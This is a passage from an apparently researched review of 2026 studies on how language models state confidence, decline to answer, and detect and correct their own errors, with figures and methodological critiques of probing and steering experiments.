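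A control experiment shows that these components respond to whether an answer is the one the model gave, and that the answer's truth makes almost no difference. In one case, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, and the correct answer was "politician". Across such cases, substituting the correct answer lowered the researchers' measure of confidence by 8.5. Substituting a plausible wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7, and an absurd one, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.7. This fits the ownership effect in the larger models.

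Zhao and colleagues also subtracted the overconfident direction from the ten most important components. On one set of questions, the ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. Standard methods reduce the error at least as well. For example, fitting a curve from stated confidence to accuracy on labelled examples brought Llama's ECE below 0.01. The intervention is more useful as evidence that these components cause the inflated confidence.

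These results may be compatible with Kumaran's, although Kumaran found that the stored signal reflects how well an answer fits the question. Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which a true answer lowered confidence. In cases where a true answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. A model could well both evaluate its answer and have a separate bias in favour of whatever it has said.

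### Small models and the gap between probes and words

In small models, the bias can obscure the evaluation. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave seven models 524 trivia questions and told them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. On average, they stated at least 95% on 92% of the questions, and two models never stated less than 50%. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, which means their stated confidence discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers, and rescaling can't fix that.

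Stated confidence is unreliable partly because of how it is requested. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen 2.5 7B a finished answer and offered it ten confidence classes, it had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65, though it used the middle of the scale so heavily that they had to treat "Likely" as high confidence. Cacioli tested seven models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, with nearly the same classes, but put them in the same prompt that asked for the answer. Five of the seven then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. Numbers may be an especially bad format for stating confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain scenarios when it gave a number, but only 14% when it used words.

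Asking for an answer and a confidence rating in one response may make the rating less reliable. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found one direction in the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B that tracked its accuracy and another that tracked its stated confidence. The two were almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence of a disconnect because two arbitrary directions among thousands of dimensions usually are. More strikingly, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned when the model only rated its confidence, with a cosine of 0.26 (1 means identical and −1 opposite), but the cosine fell to −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same response.

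Probes can extract information that small models don't put into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while the entropy of its first output token reached 0.70 and probes reached 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token.

Cacioli trained the probes on 2,000 questions with right and wrong answers marked, while the model had no comparable training in what to say, so the probes' accuracy doesn't establish that the model knows when it is wrong and fails to say so. A probe can also detect an error accurately without predicting whether the model will fail. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters detected errors that the experimenters had inserted, with AUROCs above 0.98, but were at chance in predicting whether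 an inserted error would lead the model to a wrong answer.

Cacioli also tried to train Gemma to put the information into words. The preregistered plan was to sample ten answers per question and teach the model to state a confidence that matched the share that were correct. However, the plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and the AUROC fell to 0.51. Cacioli then departed from the plan by dropping this filter, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. Training on shuffled confidence values gave an AUROC of 0.50, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. But the trained model stated almost no confidence values other than 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The improvement also needs replication, because it comes from one training run on one model.

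### Models of 2026

Larger and newer models do better, though unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the single human volunteer's 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.117. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

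Accuracy also improves the Brier score, so it helps to separate accuracy from the quality of the stated confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence did distinguish between questions. Some of those distinctions may have been easy to make, because a quarter of the questions were practically unknowable and their wording makes that obvious. One example asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

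*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a task of filling gaps in proofs. Some other models were usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. GPT-5.2 was most dependable at its highest confidence level, where the error was below 0.01. There is also some sign of progress between generations. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), when judging other texts, newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models gave verdicts that agreed more closely with their stated confidence than those of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This agreement shows that the models were more consistent, but their verdicts could still be wrong.

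Good calibration on one task doesn't carry over reliably to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint best on ConfidenceBench, failed the screen in Cacioli's *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) because its confidence stayed high on wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested it on reading charts, where it averaged 98% confidence and 84% accuracy. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 98% confidence and 97% accuracy, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, at 89% confidence and 97% accuracy.

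Sánchez also had six models search folders of financial documents for answers, and reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. A confidence cutoff would therefore not have caught the errors. But the test had only 41 questions, and some of its conclusions depended on how the software graded the answers.

Even a well-calibrated model's confidence may be of limited use for filtering out errors. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions, many from older models such as GPT-4, and found that AUROCs clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71, the same as Gemma's stated confidence. Withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% would also discard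 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%. It falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, far higher than any method they found achieves on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

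## Does confidence decide when a model declines to answer?

Software can withhold a model's least confident answers, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation, but a model can also decline to answer. The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues is the most detailed test of whether low confidence makes a model decline. It covers GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all answering without written reasoning.

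The study uses 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, each with four answer options. For example, "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" has the options Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four. The researchers recorded the models' token-probability confidence, rescaled to match accuracy, and asked for their stated confidence in a separate prompt. Phase 2 added a fifth option, to decline. In Phase 3 the researchers steered Gemma's activations, and in Phase 4 they told the models the minimum confidence required to answer.

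### Declining freely

The Phase 2 prompt said that some questions might have no correct option, and that the model was to choose "5" if no answer was clearly correct. Every question actually had a correct option. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions | Confidence at which answering and declining are equally likely |
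|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

(The accuracies on answered questions for Gemma and Qwen follow from the shares of right and wrong answers that Kumaran and colleagues report. Their text gives slightly higher figures, 60.5% and 73.1%.)

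GPT-4o became more accurate on the questions it answered, but it also gave up many right answers. Out of 1,000 questions, it went from 637 right and 363 wrong answers to 300 right and 134 wrong, and declined the other 566. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would have got 337 of the declined questions right, or about 60%, and 229 wrong.

In the regression, Phase 1 confidence was by far the strongest predictor of whether GPT-4o declined. With the predictors on a common scale, its coefficient was 0.99, about ten times as large as those for the question's difficulty, how easily a search could retrieve relevant text, and the most important feature of the question's wording. The difficulty score is GPT-4o's own success rate, so its confidence on a particular occasion predicted declining even among questions it usually finds equally hard. Because that confidence is an imperfect guide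 to whether an answer is right, decisions based on it would also match correctness imperfectly.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence is about 77%. Their coefficient for confidence is −4.87, so if *P* is the probability of declining,

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = 4.87 × (0.77 − confidence).

At a confidence of 0.60, the right-hand side is 0.83 and *P* is 0.70. At 0.95, they are −0.88 and 0.29. So GPT-4o declines much less often when its confidence is higher, but it still declines nearly three in ten questions at a confidence of 0.95.

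The 77% figure for the even-odds point is less certain than the slope. It matches the coefficients from the regression with all the predictors when those other than confidence are set to their averages. But the published coefficients from the regression on confidence alone put the even-odds point at 2.746/4.871, or 56%, which would lower the two probabilities to 0.46 and 0.13. These results are hard to reconcile because both regressions describe the same thousand decisions.

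Confidence also leaves much of GPT-4o's declining unexplained. The researchers measured fit with a pseudo-*R*², which is 0 for predictions based only on the overall rate of declining and 1 for perfect predictions. Confidence alone scored 0.106, and all the predictors together scored 0.139. GPT-4o used greedy decoding, so random choice can't account for much of the remainder, and something else affects which questions it declines.

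### Following an instructed threshold

In Phase 4, the researchers told the model to estimate the chance that its answer was right, without writing the estimate down. If the estimate was above a threshold, the model was to answer. Otherwise, it was to choose "5", which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

If a model followed this instruction exactly, the threshold at which it switched from answering to declining would equal its confidence. For GPT-4o, the fitted rule, in percentage points, was

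even-odds threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold set in the prompt equals 1.80 × its confidence − 97.6, with both in percentage points. At 80% confidence, this even-odds threshold is about 46%. If the prompt sets that threshold, GPT-4o declines half of the questions on which it is 80% confident, although the instruction is to answer them all. At 60% confidence, the even-odds threshold is only about 10%. The −97.6 reflects a strong general reluctance to answer. Each extra point of confidence raises the even-odds threshold by 1.8 points, so the reluctance matters less when confidence is high.

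The switch from answering to declining is also gradual. According to the fitted rule, GPT-4o at 80% confidence declines 75% of the time when the threshold is 80%, and still declines 18% of the time when the threshold is zero. The other models followed the instruction more closely. At 80% confidence, they were equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold was about 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

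Some of GPT-4o's apparent caution may come from the measurement. The 80% is a token probability that the researchers rescaled afterwards, and it could well be higher than the private estimate the prompt asks GPT-4o to make. The prompt also makes declining attractive, because it lets GPT-4o get advice from an all-knowing model without penalty.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the threshold changes the model's decision rule but leaves its underlying confidence largely unchanged. Their main evidence is that Phase 1 confidence still predicts whether the model declines to answer across thresholds. However, they recorded that confidence in a separate run with no threshold in the prompt, so no threshold could have changed it. When they measured the probabilities during Phase 4, the threshold had already affected them. The results show that confidence and the instruction both influence the decision,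 but not that they act at separate stages.

### How much depends on the prompt

With GPT-4o's Phase 4 prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and chose the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. This choice favors a strong effect of the threshold but not of confidence, so the finding that Gemma's confidence also predicted its decisions is still informative. But Gemma may behave quite differently under a prompt that wasn't selected this way.

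Llama 3.1 70B raises a similar problem. The researchers excluded it because it hardly ever declined, so the consistent result across four models comes only from models that declined often enough to study.

A follow-up by the study's first author, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), directly measured the effect of the prompt's wording. Models first answered questions, then saw their answers and were asked whether to send each one to a user or abstain. The standard prompt contained a warning much like the one in Phase 2. Removing that warning cut GPT-4o's rate of declining from 72.2% to 34.6% on the SimpleQA questions. With both prompts, all four models in this comparison declined to send wrong answers more often than right ones, so their decisions still tracked accuracy to some extent.

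### Steering Gemma

In Phase 3 of the original study, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, both averaged over layers 30–40.

In the mediation analysis, a shift in confidence accounted for 67% of this effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for 26%. The researchers calculated the first figure from two estimates. Each unit of steering changed the gap between the best answer's probability and the decline option's probability by 0.11, and each unit of that gap changed the log-odds of declining by −5.15. The product is −0.55 after rounding, which is 67% of steering's total effect of −0.82.

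A direct effect of −0.32, another 39% of the total, remained after accounting for both routes. The three percentages add up to 132%, so they are not shares of a whole. The researchers acknowledge that the effects don't sum in a logistic model. They also estimated the change in the rule from the same decisions it is supposed to explain, which weakens the 26% figure.

A more serious objection is that the steering may have changed Gemma's choice directly, because the steering direction, like the main mediator, is based on the gap between the best answer and the decline option. The high-confidence and low-confidence groups differed in the average probability of the best answer (0.64 and 0.29), but also in the probability of declining (0.12 and 0.27).

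Steering raised the probability of the best answer as it lowered that of declining, but some of this increase would occur without any change in confidence, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Before steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and the decline option 0.25. If an intervention only removed the decline option, the 0.37 would rise to 0.37/0.75, or about 0.49. A better measure would be the best answer's share of the total probability on the four real options, which would rise if confidence increased but stay the same if steering only made the model more likely to answer.

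The accuracy figures also suggest that confidence had a fairly loose hold on the steered model. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered only 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Had it simply kept the third of questions with the highest token-probability confidence, its accuracy would have been around 67%. (This assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, with the AUROC of 0.63 that the researchers measured for Gemma.)

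Steering a model along a direction that has little to do with confidence can change how often it declines. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied three reasons for declining in Qwen3-4B, a small open model: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant phrase. For missing knowledge, one prompt might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other who wrote an invented novel. They used the average difference in activations over 64 pairs as the direction for each reason. Adding any of the three directions made the model decline more, subtracting it generally made the model decline less, and random directions had no effect.

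The directions also affected whether the model declined for other reasons. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked who plays "Susie Trenton" in the film *When We First Met*, which has no such character. Qwen reasoned that it didn't recall her and declined to name anyone. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, Qwen named an invented actress. The three directions had cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 with one another, which is small but well above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in a model of this size. They seem to share a general inclination to decline, and a direction built like Gemma's could easily include it.

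However, the same example makes the objection harder to apply. After steering, Qwen's written reasoning described Susie Trenton as one of the main characters, so the intervention changed what the model treated as known as well as whether it answered. An inclination to decline and a sense of not knowing may not be separate inside the model. If so, no steering direction would isolate one from the other.

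To address the objection, Kumaran derived two different directions from the activations of Gemma 4 31B, running without written reasoning. Kumaran recorded these activations just after the answer, before any prompt had mentioned declining. Kumaran found one direction by comparing, among correct answers only, the 100 with the highest stated confidence to the 100 with the lowest, and the other by making the same comparison for token-probability confidence. Kumaran then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other and added what was left at the point where the model decided whether to send its answer.

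Steering Gemma 4's activations towards low stated confidence made it decline more often. Steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already declined only about 15% of the time. Steering along the direction for token-probability confidence also changed its decisions. The model had no option to decline when the activations were recorded, so that option's probability can't have contaminated these directions. These results are better causal evidence than the original experiment, but they don't establish that the directions represent an estimate of whether the answer is right. The directions could instead represent an inclination to stand by the answer, which a model could form before it has the option to decline.

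### Why stated confidence predicts declining

In the original study, stated confidence was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the four models, its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token-probability confidence. Yet adding stated confidence to a regression that already included token-probability confidence and the other controls improved the prediction of declining in every model. For GPT-4o in Phase 2, it raised the pseudo-*R*² from 0.153 to 0.215. For Gemma, stated confidence predicted declining better than token-probability confidence did.

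Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model deciding whether to decline uses a second-order signal, an evaluation of its own answer. A model forms its stated confidence largely by evaluating its finished answer, and it may combine a similar evaluation with the strength of the evidence for each option when it decides. Stated confidence and confidence based on the evidence for each option are only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43), so each can provide information that the other lacks.

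The follow-up proposes that stated confidence mainly measures how ready the model is to stand by its answer. It tested seven models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would decline better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For token-probability confidence, the average difference was close to zero.

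This difference is not very surprising in itself. Suppose a model declines exactly when its stated confidence is below 70%. Stated confidence then predicts declining with an AUROC of 1, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran tried to get around this problem by subtracting from stated confidence the part that token-probability confidence could predict. In the models without written reasoning, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for declining and 0.49, or about chance, for correctness.

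Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor declining. This holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. A model that overrates an answer because it contains a familiar name will probably make the same mistake when deciding whether to answer. The remainder would then predict declining but not correctness, even if the model were trying to estimate correctness both times.

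People show the same pattern. When Koriat and Goldsmith asked misleading questions, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, but it still closely predicted which questions they answered. The natural explanation is that they were judging, badly, whether their answers were right. Kumaran's results are compatible with that explanation for language models, and Kumaran agrees that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence.

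The models' activations contain much more information about whether they will decline than about whether they are right. In the original study, a probe on Gemma 3's activations just before it answered in Phase 1 predicted whether it would decline in Phase 2. The prediction had an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers removed what stated and token-probability confidence could explain. The question's difficulty and wording accounted for almost none of this. A probe for correctness at the same token reached only 0.59, and it added nothing to the two confidence measures in predicting whether the model would decline.

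Familiarity could be part of the explanation. Itai and colleagues describe *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which found a circuit that makes the model decline by default and is suppressed when the model recognises a name. If the circuit is suppressed when it shouldn't be, the model makes up an answer. But recognising a name requires only the question, and the question alone doesn't account for most of the signal in Gemma 4. A probe could predict the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had processed the options, and 0.94 just after the answer.

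No independent group appears to have repeated the four-phase study, and neither it nor the follow-up includes the strongest models of late 2026. The follow-up extended the behavioral result to four models that reason in writing: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B. On each of four sets of questions, all four models declined more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

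Gemma 4's decisions were much less related to accuracy. On the SimpleQA questions, its activations almost perfectly predicted which answers it would withhold, but it withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones.

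## Can a model catch and correct its own mistakes?

A model can sensibly decline a question if it judges that its answer is probably wrong, but to correct the answer it must also find a better one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues tested both abilities on 7,227 trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection. They first asked Gemma 3 27B for a short answer and a confidence rating, with no explanation. In a second prompt, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct (Y or N). In a third, they showed it the question, its answer and its verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer to be.

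### Checking a finished answer

Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. More than four-fifths of the answers it did reject were wrong. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Gemma rejected about 31 of every 100 wrong answers it gave and changed 30 of those. It also changed about 19 that it had just confirmed. Around a third of these 49 new answers were right, so Gemma fixed roughly one error in six. Qwen 2.5 7B rejected half of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%.

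Checking may not explain all of these gains. Kumaran and colleagues used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't account for the better second answers. But the first prompt prohibited reasoning, and the second answers often included it. Gemma might have improved just as much if the researchers had asked the question again in the looser format, without showing the first answer. The third prompt also included the verdict, so when Gemma changed an answer it had rejected, it may simply have been responding to the letter N.

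Token-probability confidence did not help predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject. Its AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence. (An appendix table gives 0.53 and 0.70, which support the same finding.) Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma detects errors with a second-order signal. The result shows that detection uses something other than the average probability of the answer's tokens, but the signal could still be first-order, such as the probabilities of rival answers.

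The 0.74 measures how well stated confidence predicts Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is correct, since every answer in that comparison was wrong. A general tendency to stand by its answers could raise both Gemma's confidence ratings and its chance of answering Y.

Gemma seems to form much of its verdict on an answer before it is asked to verify it. It stores a confidence signal at the newline after the answer, which comes before the request to verify. A probe on the newline's activations predicted, with an AUROC of 0.96, which wrong answers Gemma would reject. Across all questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

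Predicting which revisions would succeed was much harder. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 and a probe of the activations at the newline had an AUROC of 0.61. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations encode whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. The evidence is weak because a classifier given only the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted whether second answers were right with an AUROC of 0.59. If that figure covers the same revisions, the activations add very little to what the text alone predicts.

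The probe did better elsewhere, with an AUROC of 0.68 for Qwen and 0.86 for Gemma on judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, a probe trained on revisions in either of Gemma's two tasks was near chance on the other (0.55 and 0.48), so Gemma doesn't seem to have a general signal that an error is fixable.

### Does the newline signal cause error detection?

Kumaran and colleagues tested this with patching on 1,000 of the questions. They used *d*′ to measure how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages over other questions reduced *d*′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline's original activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Restoring the token after the newline had no effect, even though a probe could decode the verdict there.

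Overwriting the newline alone had no effect on *d*′. Overwriting the last token of the answer destroyed error detection in the early and middle layers, and overwriting both tokens did more damage. At layer 27, *d*′ was 0.82 when only the answer token was overwritten and 0.31 when both were. The newline's activations are therefore enough to restore most of Gemma's error detection, but they are not necessary, because the answer token carries much of the same information.

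The restored activations may include the answer, which later layers could evaluate from scratch. The experiments also measured only the Y or N verdict, so they provide no evidence that the newline signal makes Gemma revise an answer or helps it find the right one.

### A model's own errors and other people's

Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't written. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions and presented them to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 59% of its own errors on these questions, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones.

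Gemma's knowledge could explain much of this gap, although it looks like favouritism. GPT-4o's errors cover the whole set of questions, most of which Gemma had answered correctly, while Gemma's own errors are all on questions it got wrong. When Gemma replaced one of GPT-4o's answers, its new answer was right at least 83% of the time.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) removes this difference by showing models the same error either in their own text or in someone else's. Most models were worse at correcting it in their own. This deficit, which the paper calls a blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models also wrote far fewer correction markers (words that signal a change of course) after their own errors. Forcing the model to write such a marker shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could evidently fix many of these errors but did not start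 doing so on their own.

### Revising without feedback

Earlier research on self-correction was discouraging. A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, as described in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside information about whether it was wrong. Some of the improvements in other papers had depended on giving the model that information.

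Stav and colleagues then had five newer models answer questions and revise their answers without feedback. The table shows results for two of the developers' models, as percentages of all questions. Solving a SAT problem means finding true and false values that satisfy a logical formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level questions.

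| Task | Model | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| HLE, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
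| HLE, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

The final accuracies don't show how differently the models revised their answers across tasks. On SAT problems, neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one. On HLE, Haiku changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose slightly only because it also corrected some wrong answers. That is closer to guessing again than to catching mistakes. Across the BBEH tasks, revision helped more where other models had judged the answers easier to verify.

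Haiku also played Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, which is a clear case of control without monitoring.

The older negative finding and the newer gains are compatible. A second look helps a model that can check an answer more easily than it can produce one, but if checking requires the same knowledge the model lacked the first time, it has little basis for deciding what to change. Even the SAT gains can't be attributed to error detection alone, because revising also gives a model more text in which to work on the problem.

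A model can also fix an error without detecting it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models their own wrong solutions to school maths problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 82% of them incorrect but fixed 27% when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 10% incorrect but fixed 29%, perhaps by solving the problems again. Li concludes that detection and correction are largely independent. However, the detection test included no correct solutions, so a model that labelled everything incorrect would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 82% may therefore reflect a tendency to label solutions incorrect, whether or not they are.

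### Recovering from steering

Models sometimes catch a mistake while they are still writing. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* by causing mistakes deliberately. They asked a model for everyday explanations, such as how to organise a closet, and steered it towards an unrelated topic at every token. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content.

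In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. Llama began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 for relevance and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

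Llama 3.3 70B restarted like this in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. About half of the restarts led to a better attempt, so it recovered in 3.8% of the steered responses. Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models recovered in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 responses. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any response that drifted back to the topic without comment. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether Llama 3.3 70B did better because of its size, its architecture or its training. All five models are also old by the standards of 2026.

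Llama may restart because it detects the disturbance in its activations or, more simply, because it detects that the text it has already written is off topic. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues started Llama's replies with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses and applied no steering. Llama restarted in 7.0–13.5% of these cases, compared with 2–3% for steered responses to the same prompts. About 95% of the restarts without steering succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

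The off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a restart. The comparison exaggerates how much steering suppresses restarts, because prefixes could come only from responses that stayed off topic for long enough, which excluded prompts where the steered model had corrected itself early. Even so, a restart doesn't require an internal error signal. Llama is monitoring its output here, using information available to any reader.

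On-topic text in the context may only partly explain why Llama stays on topic after correcting itself. For 447 recoveries, the researchers compared three kinds of steered text and scored each for relevance. Responses with no helpful text before them scored 8.7. Responses that continued from an ordinary on-topic passage, matched in length to the text after Llama's correction, scored 30.4. The text Llama wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore accounts for about 22 points of the 46-point gain, or roughly half.

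McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the other half. Llama's explicit correction may be a more effective context than an ordinary passage, or correcting may engage other mechanisms inside the model. Selection probably contributes too, because the paper counts a recovery only if the later attempt scores higher than the first. The 54.5 therefore comes only from responses that had improved, while the 30.4 comes from unfiltered continuations.

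The researchers also looked for features involved in restarting. They compared Llama's activations on correct pairs of prompts and responses with its activations on shuffled pairs, and found 26 features whose activity differed. Setting these to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, while zeroing random features with similar activity left the rate at 7.9%. So the 26 features contribute to restarts, but they don't all specifically detect off-topic text. About half were at least as active when the response was on topic, and zeroing either that half or the rest reduced restarts on a separate set of prompts. Some may just help produce phrases like "wait".

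Getting a model to restart is much easier than making its restarts succeed. When McKenzie and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself straying, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses, but still only about half of them led to a better attempt. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of going off topic and recovering, applying the training only to the recovery. The model restarted more often as it saw more of these examples, but the share of restarts that helped stayed flat. They tried only one training recipe and did not steer the model during training.

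### Doubt in the middle of a solution

The errors in steered responses are glaring. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) instead examined ordinary errors on maths problems that a model solved only some of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 output their confidence after every step, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each failed solution.

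Stated confidence at that step averaged between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model. It fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at fewer than 2% of the other models' errors. Wrong steps tend to come late, so step number alone would identify them with an AUROC of about 0.7. Among steps at the same position, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56.

Theron then replaced the confidence figures at the wrong step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. Llama reached the right answer 20.8% of the time when the stated confidence was 10%, and 10.6% of the time when it was 95%. For Phi-4, the success rates were 24.5% and 2.0%, though from only 25 partial solutions. The models could act on doubt when it appeared in the text, but rarely expressed any themselves.

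Doubt also did harm when it was misplaced. In a version of the test that told the model to re-examine its work if its confidence was below 50%, inserting 10% at a wrong step raised Llama's success rate by 15.9 points. Inserting it at a sound step lowered the rate by 22.8 points. Suppose a separate program inserts doubt wherever it suspects an error, and a share *p* of its suspicions are right. The program helps only if

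15.9*p* > 22.8(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above 0.59. For Mistral, the equivalent figure is 0.81. Prompting a model to reconsider everything is therefore a poor substitute for detecting errors.

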